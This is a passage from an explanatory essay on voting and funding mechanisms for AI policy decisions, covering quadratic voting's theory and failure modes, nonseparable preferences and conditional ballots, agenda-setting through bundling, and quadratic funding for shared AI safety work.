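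To see why p differs between voters, suppose that stakes favour the slowdown on average. If its supporters had a very large lead, a close result would be so unlikely that nobody would have a reason to buy votes. If the lead were tiny, many opponents would find it worthwhile to overturn the result single-handedly. In equilibrium, the lead is just large enough that only an opponent with nearly the largest possible stake would pay to overturn it. A typical voter buys a number of votes proportional to their stake divided by N, so the total lead stays about the same size however many people vote.

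Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. An extremist expects a large purchase to change the result, while an ordinary voter expects almost no effect, so the two face very different values of p. If the electorate contains an extremist, the decision goes the wrong way. But the chance that any one voter is an extremist is proportional to 1/N², so the chance that the electorate contains one is proportional to 1/N. All the other voters buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their stakes, so without an extremist the total favors the right decision.

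When stakes for and against are balanced on average, the result is always in doubt, no extremists appear, and everyone buys more votes than when stakes are unbalanced. The number a typical voter buys falls only with the fourth root of N, so one in an electorate 10,000 times larger buys a tenth as many.

The assumption that stakes are independent is doubtful for AI, because a serious accident would change millions of people's stakes at once. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) considered voters who are unsure how the electorate feels overall and take their own opinion as a clue. Opponents of a popular slowdown therefore expect a closer vote than its supporters do, and buy more votes for the same stake. This favours the side that ought to lose, though in Weyl's examples quadratic voting never wasted more than 5%, while majority voting usually wasted more than 10%. In an example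 based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, quadratic voting wasted 4% and majority voting 47%. Majority voting did better when stakes were spread symmetrically, wasting nothing while quadratic voting wasted up to 2.2%.

Weyl used approximations instead of full proofs. He was at least 90% confident in the results he labelled claims and about 75% confident in those he labelled conjectures. These comparisons are based on conjectures.

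Voters may also simply misjudge p, since few people know the chance that their vote will matter. Suppose stakes are balanced on average and the errors have nothing to do with them. If s is the standard deviation of the errors, relative to the average guess, Weyl's formula for the waste in a large electorate is

1/2 – 1/(2√(1 + s²))

With s at 0.75, quadratic voting wastes 10%, about as much as majority voting does when stakes follow a bell curve. The errors may do more harm than random ones would. Eguia and colleagues point out that if people who favour the worse option also overrate their own influence, they can overturn the right decision. A campaign that convinced one side of the AI debate that the vote was very close could have this effect.

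Researchers disagree about whether quadratic voting helps when voters differ in what they know as well as what they want. Weyl constructed an example in which it pools voters' information but majority voting does not. However, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites work by Benhaim and colleagues in which the rising price encourages better-informed voters to abstain, so quadratic voting can do worse than voting at a constant price. If the staff of AI laboratories know most about the danger, their abstention would be a serious loss.

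### Money or credits

Voting with money gives the rich more influence, so most organisers hand out equal budgets of credits instead. Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed this for public elections in 2017. Each voter would divide their credits among several referendums, and v votes on any one of them would cost v² credits.

This changes more than the currency. A voter who spends less money can buy something else with it, but unspent credits are worthless, so everyone spends them all. Voters therefore no longer compare the slowdown with everything else that money can buy, only with the other issues on the ballot. With B credits, the best number of votes on issue i is

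v(i) = √B × u(i)p(i) / √(sum of u(j)²p(j)² over all issues j)

A person whose stakes were all ten times larger would cast the same votes. So credits can show which issues a person cares about most, but not whether one person cares more than another.

If the slowdown is the only issue and everyone has 100 credits, Ana, Ben and Chen each cast ten votes on it. The slowdown loses by ten votes, and would also lose under majority rule. If there is a second issue that matters to Ana as much as the slowdown does but doesn't matter to Chen, and p is the same for both issues, Ana casts 7.1 votes on each. Chen still casts ten votes against the slowdown and so outvotes Ana, even though Chen's stake in it is a fifth of hers.

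Lalley and Weyl's theorem therefore does not carry over unchanged. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal account of a credit vote among several options. It argues that similar results should hold in large populations, because voters spend less as the population grows, so eventually any budget is enough. But voters spend less because they prefer to keep their money, and nobody has a reason to keep credits. The result of a credit vote matches total stakes only if people have about equally much at stake across the whole ballot. A voter who fears for their life and one who is mildly curious about AI don't meet that condition, unless the second cares a great deal about something else on the ballot.

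Credits still have an advantage over ordinary ballots, because they let a minority concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, two people cast one vote each for one option, and a third person wins by casting three votes for the other. Georgescu and colleagues also show that tactical voting remains possible, since a voter can sometimes gain by supporting another option more strongly than their real favourite.

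### More than two options

A real decision might be between a slowdown, a complete stop and no change. If people can only vote in favour of options, they have reason to spend everything on the two that seem likely to win, and a good compromise can lose because everyone expects it to lose.

Eguia and colleagues solve this by also selling votes against options. Each voter casts any number of positive or negative votes on each option, pays in proportion to the sum of the squares of those numbers, and receives an equal share of what each other voter pays. A random draw then picks the winner, with option k's chance proportional to exp(V(k)), where V(k) is its net vote. With two options, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if it is ahead by one vote and a 99.3% chance if it is ahead by five. They prove that as the group grows, the chance of choosing the option with the highest total value approaches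 100% and each person's payment approaches zero.

In their example, 300 voters belong to two camps. In AI terms, each voter in the first camp values no change at 3, a slowdown at 2 and a stop at 0, while each voter in the second values no change at 0, a slowdown at 2 and a stop at 3. When the camps are about equal, the slowdown has the highest total value. It would never win an ordinary ballot in which everyone voted for their favourite, but it wins more than 96% of the time under the quadratic rule. It still wins more than 57% of the time when every voter wrongly believes that nearly everyone belongs to the first camp.

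*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) works out what the same rule guarantees in groups of any size. Let T be the total value of the best option divided by the largest stake that any one person has. With two options and a suitably chosen price, the group is guaranteed at least half of the best option's value, or the fraction 1 – (2/T)^(2/5) of it if that is higher. This fraction is 79% when T is 100 and 97% when T is 10,000. For Ana, Ben and Chen, T is only 1, because all of the slowdown's value goes to Ana, so the guarantee is one half. A committee of five laboratories would not do much better. With m options, the general guarantee falls to 1/m, which is no more than picking one at random would achieve.

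Monroe and Waggoner also combined the vote with a prediction market. Participants first forecast how each option would affect people who can't vote, which for AI would include foreigners. The organiser then adds simulated voters whose stakes match the forecasts. Because the final draw gives every option some chance of being chosen, the organiser can pay forecasters using Chen and colleagues' fix for decision markets. Nobody can then expect to earn more from their forecasts by changing their votes. In large groups, a voter who lies in their forecasts loses more than they could gain from the lie.

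This design requires someone to eventually measure the effect on outsiders, or find a reasonable stand-in for it. The guarantees also assume that voters already know what each option is worth to them, and Ana doesn't know this.

### One voter with many names

Ana's five votes cost 25 under one name, but 5 if she registers under five names and buys one vote with each. Splitting votes evenly across n names divides their cost by n, or multiplies the votes that a given sum buys by √n. Economists and computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

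In the example, Ben could change the result by voting under two names. The 9 he planned to spend on three votes would buy 4.24 votes if he split it between the two names, and the slowdown would fail by about a quarter of a vote. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) emphasises that Lalley and Weyl's proof depends on each participant having exactly one account, which blockchain organisations generally cannot check. A false name helps even more in a credit vote because it comes with its own budget. With 100 credits per name, each extra name can add as many as ten votes.

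False names would corrupt an ordinary election too, and a state with a good electoral roll can prevent most of them. It is harder to stop real people from coordinating their votes. Suppose a voter's first vote costs $1 and a laboratory spends $1 million. It gets 1,000 votes if it buys them itself, but 100,000 if it pays 10,000 employees to spend $100 each as it directs.

Weyl estimated how large such schemes would have to be to do real damage in an electorate the size of California's, assuming that a few people have very large stakes. If nobody expects cheating, a secret pact of three to seven people could be enough, as could one or two dozen false names held by the person with the most extreme stake. That is hardly better than the pivotal mechanism, which any two people can defeat. But once voters suspect a pact, they expect a closer result and buy more votes themselves, so doing much harm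 would take about a thousand conspirators or hundreds of thousands of false names.

Members of a pact also have reason to cheat on one another. When stakes are evenly balanced, each member gains by buying fewer votes than they promised, which makes the pact harder to sustain. This protection is weaker when one side is well ahead, because a member who knows that the others have already bought half the votes needed can buy the rest cheaply. None of this protects much against collusion in a vote among a few laboratories.

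Some pacts save money without changing the result. In one that Georgescu and colleagues describe, opponents agree to withdraw votes that would cancel each other out. If Ben and Chen withdraw their four votes and Ana withdraws four of her five, the slowdown still passes by one vote, but the three spend 1 instead of 35. When people vote with credits, the pact's members can use the credits they save to outvote everybody else on other issues.

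Other voters trade support. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about a different project. With 100 credits apiece, each can cast ten votes for their own project. If both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets 14.1 votes. This increases each project's votes by a factor of √2, the same gain a voter would get by splitting their credits between two registered names.

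Outsiders can also bribe voters. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) finds that quadratic voting may help a briber, because it gives more weight to small accounts. But if greater influence makes the owners of those accounts care more about the result, their votes become more expensive to buy.

Researchers have proposed several defences:

- Georgescu and colleagues recommend complete secrecy, so that nobody can prove how they voted. A briber then cannot check what the money bought, and partners in a pact cannot check on each other.
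- *New Online Communities* (2023) describes work by Miller, Weyl and Erichsen on discounting votes from people who belong to the same groups, and proposes using machine learning to find false identities from voting patterns.
- *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) shows how to adapt one such discount from quadratic funding to quadratic voting.

The strictest discount would treat Ana's five names as one voter, so her 5 credits would buy 2.2 votes instead of 5. But the same discount would apply to five honest colleagues who happened to agree. Somebody also has to decide which groups count, and in a vote on AI that person could tilt the result by grouping laboratory staff but not members of a campaign, or the reverse. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that false identities are a worse problem when AI agents can create accounts cheaply.

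When the voters are countries, how many voters there are is a political question. If the 27 members of the European Union voted separately, they could cast 5.2 times as many votes as a single country that spent the same total. A state that lost the vote could also ignore the result.

### Trials in Colorado and elsewhere

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in spring 2019. More than 100 bills were competing for money, The Colorado Sun (2019) reported. Together they would have cost over $120 million, but budget writers had set aside $40 million. In earlier years, each lawmaker had picked 10 or 15 bills, and the most popular ones became the party's platform. That method did not show how strongly lawmakers felt about each bill. According to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 lawmakers each had 100 tokens to divide among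 107 bills, and nobody spent all 100 on one bill. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes, an average of about one and a half per lawmaker.

Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting, or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021) described a similar vote by the party two years later, again with 100 credits for each Democratic lawmaker. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* reports that some Republicans and several state agencies also used the method before 2023, and that it gave leaders a clearer picture of priorities. However, RadicalxChange helped design the votes, and a clearer ranking is not necessarily a better one. Lawmakers who work together every day could also easily trade support.

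Secret ballots protect against such trades, but they caused problems in Colorado's legislature. KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022) reported that party leaders received a bar chart of the results but kept it from the public, even though the results helped decide which bills survived. This raised questions about whether the votes broke the state's open-meetings rules, and legal challenges followed. Citizens can reasonably vote in secret, but they expect to know how their representatives voted. A legislature using quadratic voting to set AI policy would have to choose between protecting against collusion and being accountable to the public.

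Judges of Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government-backed contest for public projects, each had 99 points to spend on votes. Ten votes for one project would take 100 points, so a judge could cast at most nine for a favourite, leaving 18 points that could only go to other projects. Organisers considered quadratic voting a success because judges no longer followed one another's choices as they had in previous years.

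Volt Germany, a political party, used quadratic voting at a congress in Leipzig to rank topics for its manifesto. On education, most members cast two or three votes and a minority cast five to seven, a difference in intensity that a show of hands would not have shown. But the organisers had no independent measure of members' stakes to compare with these votes.

Experiments can supply such a comparison. Eguia and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Alessandra Casella and Luis Sánchez on four California ballot propositions. Combining quadratic voting with storable votes, which people can save on one issue and use on another, increased voters' total welfare. Eguia and colleagues still do not recommend their own money-based version for democratic elections, because it gives wealthy voters more weight. They consider it better suited to large groups such as shareholders or the 300,000 member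 firms of the US Chamber of Commerce.

Optimism, the blockchain project that later tested futarchy, used quadratic voting in the first round of a programme that rewards completed work, then replaced it. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) lists a different rule for each of the next three rounds: an average of voters' allocations, then two rules based on the median.

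There is no well-known case of a government or an AI company using quadratic voting to decide an AI policy, but the method has had more technical uses in AI. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), several language models score one another's answers to a problem, each with a budget of 100 points, and the system adds the square roots of the points to choose an answer. False identities are not a concern because the operator decides how many models take part.

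## Writing the ballot when one answer depends on another

Colorado's lawmakers divided their credits among 107 bills. A lawmaker who wanted either of two expensive bills, but not both, had no way to express that with credits. Ordinary referendums have the same limitation. Both methods work best when voters' preferences are separable, meaning that what they want on some issues doesn't depend on the results of the others.

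Beveridge and Calaway (2020), in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters*, give a formal definition. Take any group of issues S. Let x and y be two possible sets of results for S, and let z and z′ be two possible sets of results for all the other issues. S is separable for a voter if

(x, z) is at least as good as (y, z) exactly when (x, z′) is at least as good as (y, z′)

for every choice of x, y, z and z′. The voter's preferences are completely separable if this holds for every group of issues. Quadratic voting needs slightly more, because a stake of 50 in one issue has to stay at 50 whatever else passes.

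In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe a voter who supports both longer prison sentences and new prisons, but thinks existing prisons are overcrowded. This voter would most like both proposals to pass, then neither, then new prisons alone, then longer sentences alone. They want the prisons only if the sentences pass, so a simple yes or no on prisons can't express their view. If half the voters want both proposals and half want neither, separate votes can easily pass one without the other, which almost nobody likes.

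### Three popular programmes and one budget

Suppose a government can afford any two of three AI programmes: public computing for researchers, a safety institute and chip subsidies. Ana, Ben and Chen each rank a different pair first, then the other two pairs, then any single programme, then nothing. They all rank funding all three programmes last, because it would exceed the budget.

| | Public computing | Safety institute | Chip subsidies |
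|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

All three programmes pass. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives the same kind of example, with three roommates who vote to get a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that a majority vote on each issue can produce the combination that every voter ranks last.

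More voters wouldn't help, since a million copies of Ana, Ben and Chen would get the same result. Credits wouldn't help either. If each person spreads their credits evenly over the three programmes, each programme still wins by one person's share. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) found in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* that, in their model, concern about total cost is enough to make preferences nonseparable, so most spending ballots are open to this problem.

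This could not happen if everyone's preferences were separable, because a majority would want each programme that passed, whatever happened to the others. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* states two further guarantees for separable preferences. Voting on each issue selects the package that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one, and no voter can guarantee themselves a better result by voting insincerely. A single voter with nonseparable preferences can break the first guarantee.

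The multiple-elections paradox is a milder version, in which the winning combination is one that nobody voted for. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2024) gives an example with 13 voters and three issues. Three voters support only the first issue, three only the second and three only the third. Of the other four, one supports all three issues and the other three each support a different pair. Every issue fails by 7 votes to 6, although nobody voted against all three.

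In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) found that none of about 1.7 million Los Angeles county voters was on the winning side of all 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 28 propositions allow 268 million combinations, and a winning combination that nobody voted for in full is a problem only if people dislike it.

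### A rival that is not on the ballot

Competition creates the same difficulty in a vote on a single issue. Suppose a voter values a one-year slowdown as follows.

| | The rival slows too | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Her country slows | +50 | –20 |
| Her country carries on | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the rival slows if her country does. She expects a slowdown to be worth

50q – 20(1 – q) = 70q – 20

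which is positive when q is above 2/7, or about 29%. If she puts q at 40%, she expects to gain 8 and votes yes. If she puts it at 20%, she expects to lose 6 and votes no. Her values are the same in both cases.

Suppose 100 voters all share these values, but 60 of them put q at 20% and 40 put it at 50%. A majority vote rejects the slowdown by 60 to 40. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes in proportion to what they expect to gain or lose. The 40 optimists expect to gain 15 each, or 600 in total, and the 60 pessimists expect to lose 6 each, or 360 in total, so the slowdown passes. Majority rule follows the median guess about the rival, and quadratic voting follows the average guess of 32%. Neither gives extra weight to the people who know most about the rival. An official who took the 60–40 vote as evidence that the public cares little about safety would be wrong, because everyone in the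 example would welcome a joint slowdown.

This complicates futarchy's division between voting on values and betting on beliefs. Suppose legislators define the welfare measure by weighting accident prevention and military strength. A legislator who thinks strength matters a lot if the rival is racing, and little if it isn't, can't choose a weight without guessing what the rival will do. The vote then depends on a prediction that futarchy was supposed to leave to traders.

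Legislators can keep the two separate by voting on the value of each combination. They would agree on the +50, –20 and 0 in the table, traders would forecast q, and the government would slow development if 70q – 20 was positive. But the number of values doubles with each added yes-or-no condition, so ten linked conditions would need 1,024 values.

A simpler option is to hold an ordinary vote but publish a market forecast of q beforehand. Voters who trusted the forecast would differ only in their values. But people would then have a reason to manipulate it, especially near the threshold. In a sponsored market with b at $1 million, a trader who raised the price from 25% to 30% would lose about $6,200 on average if the true chance were 25% and nobody traded against the move. That change in the forecast would be enough to switch all 100 voters in the example from no to yes.

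### Voting on whole packages

The most direct remedy is to vote on the eight possible combinations of the three programmes. Ana, Ben and Chen each vote for their favourite pair. The result is a three-way tie, but any way of breaking it gives everyone one of their top three combinations. The pivotal mechanism also works here if everyone reports a value for each combination rather than each programme.

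With n programmes, voters have 2ⁿ packages to choose from. In Endriss's example, 20 voters choose among the 1,024 combinations of ten issues. If their favourites are scattered at random, there is an 83% chance that no package gets more than one vote, so the tie-breaking rule picks the winner. Full rankings give the voting rule more information, but even six issues make 64 packages to rank. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many packages as they like, or rank them all, when only two or three propositions are related, but someone still has to determine which propositions are related.

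### Taking the questions in order

Voting on one programme at a time lets people see the earlier results. Suppose the order is computing, then the institute, then chips, and everyone supports their favourites while the money lasts. The first two programmes pass. A third would exceed the budget, so even Ben and Chen vote against chips. Everyone avoids their last choice, but Ana gets her first choice only because chips came last.

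Endriss explains why a series of majority votes cannot end with the package that would lose to every other package head to head. The final vote is between two complete packages, so the winner has beaten at least one other package.

That guarantee weakens in practice if voters look ahead. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) describes three residents who vote first on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. The first resident wants both, and prefers a court alone to a pool alone. The other two don't want both built. If everyone votes sincerely, the pool passes and the other two then block the court. Foreseeing this, the first resident votes against the pool, which fails, and the court passes.

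With more issues, this kind of foresight can lead to very bad results. Xia and colleagues constructed cases in which voters know one another's preferences perfectly, yet every voter ranks the result within a few places of the bottom. With ten issues and at least 201 voters, their formulas imply that no voter ranks the result higher than seventh from the bottom, and that 969 of the 1,024 packages would be better for everyone. In some cases, no change to the order of the issues helps. These are worst cases, and few electorates know one another's preferences that well, although the members of a committee of laboratories might.

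Two rival countries could also vote in sequence, so that the second knows how the first voted. The first would still have to guess how the second will vote, and each would prefer to go second.

### "Yes, if the rival does"

A conditional ballot lets people state the dependence directly. On the slowdown, voters would answer whether the country should slow development if its rival does, and whether it should if the rival doesn't. The voter in the example answers yes to the first question and no to the second, without estimating q. The 100 voters who split 60–40 on an ordinary ballot would all give these same two answers.

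People already think this way about other countries. According to Wikisum's *Lacy*, a set of student notes on Dean Lacy's research, many Americans during the Cold War would have let Communist journalists work freely in the United States only if American journalists could do the same in the Communist bloc.

When the proposals are on the same ballot, the simplest method is to have voters answer a question about the first proposal, then one about the second for each possible result of the first, and so on. Three proposals need seven questions, and ten need 1,023. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) defines a more flexible ballot, on which each voter lists only the links between proposals that matter to them and what they would approve in each case.

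One natural rule for counting such ballots picks the package that leaves the fewest conditional wishes unmet. *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval Voting* (2022) notes that finding this package is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large ballot. But with three programmes, a computer can check all eight packages.

When a vote depends on what a foreign rival does, counting the ballots is easy, but judging whether the rival has met the condition is hard. The rival may slow down only partly, or announce a slowdown and continue in secret. If officials wrongly conclude that the condition has been met, the voter suffers the loss of 20 that she tried to avoid. If both countries answer "yes, if the other does", their answers are consistent with both slowing and with both racing, which is a problem for the design of pledges between rivals.

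### Saving votes for later

In one version of storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, everyone has a regular vote on each issue and a single bonus vote to add to any one issue. Suppose four of seven committee members oppose a slowdown and three support it. If all three supporters use their bonus votes on this issue and only one opponent does, the slowdown wins 6 to 5.

In 2006, Casella and colleagues asked Columbia University students where they would have used a bonus vote in their student elections. The researchers estimated that minorities would have had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest when they felt especially strongly. When minorities won, total welfare rose in 85% to 95% of cases. But the bonus votes were hypothetical, so students had no reason to use them strategically.

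Like quadratic voting, storable votes measure how much people care, but they don't let voters make one answer depend on another. If Ana, Ben and Chen each add a bonus vote to a different programme they want, all three pass by 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Saving votes is more useful when decisions come months apart. A legislator could keep a vote until the rival's behaviour became clearer, though a slowdown might be less valuable by then.

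### The power to choose the package

There are usually too many packages to vote on, so someone has to shorten the list. Endriss warns that this gives that person undue power. In the budget example, Ana, Ben and Chen all prefer any pair of programmes to nothing, so a chair who lets them only accept or reject a single pair can get unanimous approval for whichever pair the chair prefers.

Bundling can also pass things that most people oppose. In this example, adapted from *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023), five legislators vote on a three-part bill. Each supports the bill if they like at least two parts.

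| | Safety institute | Chip subsidies | Liability shield for AI firms | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First legislator | For | For | For | For |
| Second | For | Against | For | For |
| Third | For | For | Against | For |
| Fourth | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Fifth | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Result | Passes 4–1 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

A vote on a package can be a poor guide to opinion on its parts. In another example from Jones and colleagues, seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine measures, although seven of the nine have majority support. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes a more extreme possibility, in which a package that matches the majority's view on every issue loses to one that takes the opposite position on every issue.

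Jones and colleagues tested how easily someone could exploit this. They took answers to 11 policy questions from a 2020 survey of American voters and assembled 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. For each committee, they searched for the way of bundling the questions that would most help an agenda-setter who held the minority view on every issue. In all 1,000 committees, the agenda-setter could win on most of the issues, usually seven or eight of the 11 and in one case ten.

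The agenda-setter knew every member's views, and the members voted sincerely. The researchers also excluded the issues with the most agreement and anyone who was neutral on any of the 11. Real committees should be harder to manipulate, though a committee chair often knows a lot about how members will vote. Random bundles did slightly more good than harm on average, so the danger comes mainly from letting an interested party design them.

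Jones and colleagues assume separable preferences, which makes issue-by-issue voting the obvious protection. But with the three programmes, voting issue by issue again produces the result that everyone ranks last. A legislature could instead let any member propose a rival package, or have a body with no stake in the result draw up the list.

Politicians can also gain by adding an issue to a debate. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, modelled two candidates with fixed positions on one issue, one of whom is ahead. If all voters have separable preferences, the leader can copy whatever the other candidate says about a new issue and stay ahead. If even one pivotal voter links the two issues, the trailing candidate may be able to take a position on the new issue that the leader cannot beat. A candidate losing an argument over an AI slowdown might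 therefore bring up chip exports, if enough voters would accept a slowdown only while exports to the rival country stayed blocked.

### How often answers depend on one another

Separable preferences would be rare if people chose their rankings at random, which they don't. Brams and colleagues calculate that a voter can rank the four possible results of two proposals in 24 ways, and that in only eight of them, the voter's wish on each proposal doesn't depend on the result of the other. For three proposals, the figure is 384 out of 40,320, or less than 1%.

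Lacy and Niou used a 2004 survey of Americans to measure how common dependence is. They asked, for example, what should happen to taxes if the government cut education spending by 25%, and if it raised it by 25%. Anyone who gave different answers had nonseparable preferences on taxes. The table shows eight of the 12 issues.

| Issue | Depending on | Share with nonseparable preferences |
|---|---|---|
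| Taxes | Education spending | 53.9% |
| Education spending | Taxes | 50.4% |
| Medicare spending | Defence spending | 36.1% |
| Immigration | National health care | 24.8% |
| Free trade | Privatising Social Security | 23.5% |
| Assault weapons ban | Background checks | 13.7% |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex adoption | 4.6% |
| Background checks | Assault weapons ban | 3.2% |

Most people had separable preferences on every issue except taxes and education spending. Dependence was most common where one decision helps to pay for another, which is a problem for ballots on AI budgets. On taxes, it was also more common among self-described moderates (59.5%), who often decide close votes, than among others (48.5%).

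The survey could have overcounted or undercounted nonseparable preferences. A respondent who answers carelessly may appear to have them, which might explain part of the surprisingly high figure for free trade and Social Security. But the survey paired each issue with only one other, so it missed any links to the rest.

None of the 12 issues involved a foreign rival. Dependence may well be more common on issues that do, because people care whether others are doing their share. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that realistic priorities can violate separability to the greatest possible degree, with half of all circumstances favouring one option and half the other. It cites research on how much people care about fair shares and fair procedures.

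### Talking before voting

Better ballots still require people to know what they want. Supporters of deliberative democracy object that people often form their preferences only by hearing evidence and answering one another's arguments. On this view, a conditional ballot about AI would mostly record first impressions in more detail. The objection is plausible for a subject as new as pacing AI, because few people have had reason to rank eight packages.

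Critics have long cited surveys to support this view, because people's answers change with the order of the questions and often differ from one year to the next. Nonseparable preferences offer another explanation. Someone who wants higher taxes only to pay for schools may answer a question about taxes differently after one about schools, without being confused about either. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy 2001) reports two survey experiments in which nonseparable preferences explained the effects of question order, while political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not. The finding about knowledge deserves some caution because, according to Wikisum, Lacy measured knowledge with only three questions in a related study in Ohio.

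Opinions also seem more stable than critics thought. *Research Profiles and Databases*, a Dartmouth College page, reports that fewer than 10% of respondents changed their positions significantly in surveys that repeatedly questioned the same people between the 1950s and the 2000s. Large changes by this small group account for the low overall consistency. But stable opinions can still be poorly informed, and those surveys asked about more familiar subjects than AI.

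There is some evidence that discussion makes votes more coherent. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, spends a day or more discussing the subject with one another and with experts, and then answers again. In a 2013 study, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared the answers from before and after several of these polls. After discussion, participants' rankings came closer to fitting a shared ordering of the options along a single line, which makes voting cycles less likely. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have learned more, and it did not depend on participants agreeing on what to do.

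Having options along a line is different from having separable preferences, and discussion may make preferences less separable. Someone who supports all three AI programmes may learn during the discussion that the country can afford only two, and then want the third only if another fails. This preference is better informed, but a simple ballot is less suitable for recording it.

Discussion can allow voters to bargain. Chen could agree to vote against chip subsidies in return for Ana's support on a later issue, which would keep the group within its budget. Lacy and Niou found that both trading votes and voting in sequence prevent results that everyone ranks last. Both are easier in legislatures than in referendums, so Lacy and Niou suggest that referendums bring more people into a decision but lower the quality of their participation.

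Secret ballots protect quadratic voting against bribery, but they would also stop Ana from checking that Chen kept the bargain. Legislators who want to trade votes therefore need to settle the package publicly.

Deliberation helps least with the question about the rival. A citizens' assembly could hear from intelligence experts and narrow the range of its members' estimates of q. But the rival's leaders would not take part, and if they knew that the assembly's decision depended on whether q was above 2/7, they would have a reason to mislead it.

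## Funding what competitors leave unbuilt

Voters can only choose among programmes that somebody is ready to build and pay for. Much of the work that would make AI safer, such as tests for dangerous abilities and software that blocks AI-aided cyberattacks, benefits every developer, whoever pays for it. Economists call these public goods, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how well the idea fits AI.

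Suppose five rival laboratories could all use a new test for deception in AI models. If total spending on the test is F million dollars, it is worth 2√F million dollars to each of them, so an extra dollar of spending brings each laboratory 1/√F dollars. A laboratory deciding alone stops giving when that return falls to one dollar, at F = 1. Once one laboratory has paid $1 million, the other four have no reason to add anything. But an extra dollar is worth 5/√F dollars to the five together, so they would gain from more spending until F reached 25, which is 25 times what donations alone would provide.

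Rival developers do pool some money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute has gathered £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and funded 60 of more than 800 applications. These sums exclude what firms spend on the safety of their own models, but the number of rejected applicants suggests that good projects may be going unfunded.

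A sponsor could encourage donations by matching them at a fixed rate, as New York City does when it adds $6 to each dollar of small campaign donations. But projects need different rates, so a fixed rate would be right only by luck. Doubling every gift would raise spending on the test to $4 million, and reaching $25 million would require multiplying each gift by five. A tool with 1,000 equal beneficiaries would need a multiple of 1,000.

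### Squaring the sum of the roots

Quadratic funding adjusts the match to the number of people who benefit. Under the rule that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed, a project with gifts c₁, c₂ and so on receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

As in quadratic voting, a gift of c dollars counts as √c votes, and the project receives the square of its total votes in dollars. If 100 donors give $1 each, the project gets 100², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one donor gives $100, the project gets 10², or $100. The sponsor adds nothing in that case, since a project that only one person wants is a private purchase that nobody else needs to help pay for.

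To see why this leads to the efficient amount, let S be the sum of the square roots and let V′ᵢ be what an extra dollar of funding for the project is worth to donor i. When donor i gives one more dollar, the project gains S/√cᵢ dollars. The donor keeps giving until the benefit from that is worth just a dollar, which means

V′ᵢ = √cᵢ / S

The right-hand sides add up to 1 across all donors, so the left-hand sides do too. Once all donors have finished giving, one more dollar for the project would be worth exactly one dollar to them combined.

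In the example, each laboratory gives $1 million, and the test receives (5 × 1)², or $25 million. An extra dollar from any laboratory adds five dollars to the test's funding, which makes up for the laboratory getting only a fifth of the benefit.

Like quadratic voting, the rule is not truthful in dominant strategies. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* notes that the efficient amount is the only Nash equilibrium when selfish donors can keep adjusting their gifts in response to one another. The proof also assumes that each additional dollar spent on a project helps less than the last, and that donors ignore the cost of the subsidy. Donors probably will ignore it if a philanthropist pays, but five laboratories that expected to be taxed to cover the $20 million would give less.

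### When the pool runs dry

Under quadratic funding, the match grows with the square of the number of donors. If a thousand people give $1 each, the formula requires a subsidy of $999,000. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, mostly for the Ethereum blockchain. The rounds lasted 19 and 16 days, but in the main categories the promised matches exceeded the pool in less than four days. The pool grew by 25% during one round, which made almost no difference because the promised matches were already far larger than the pool.

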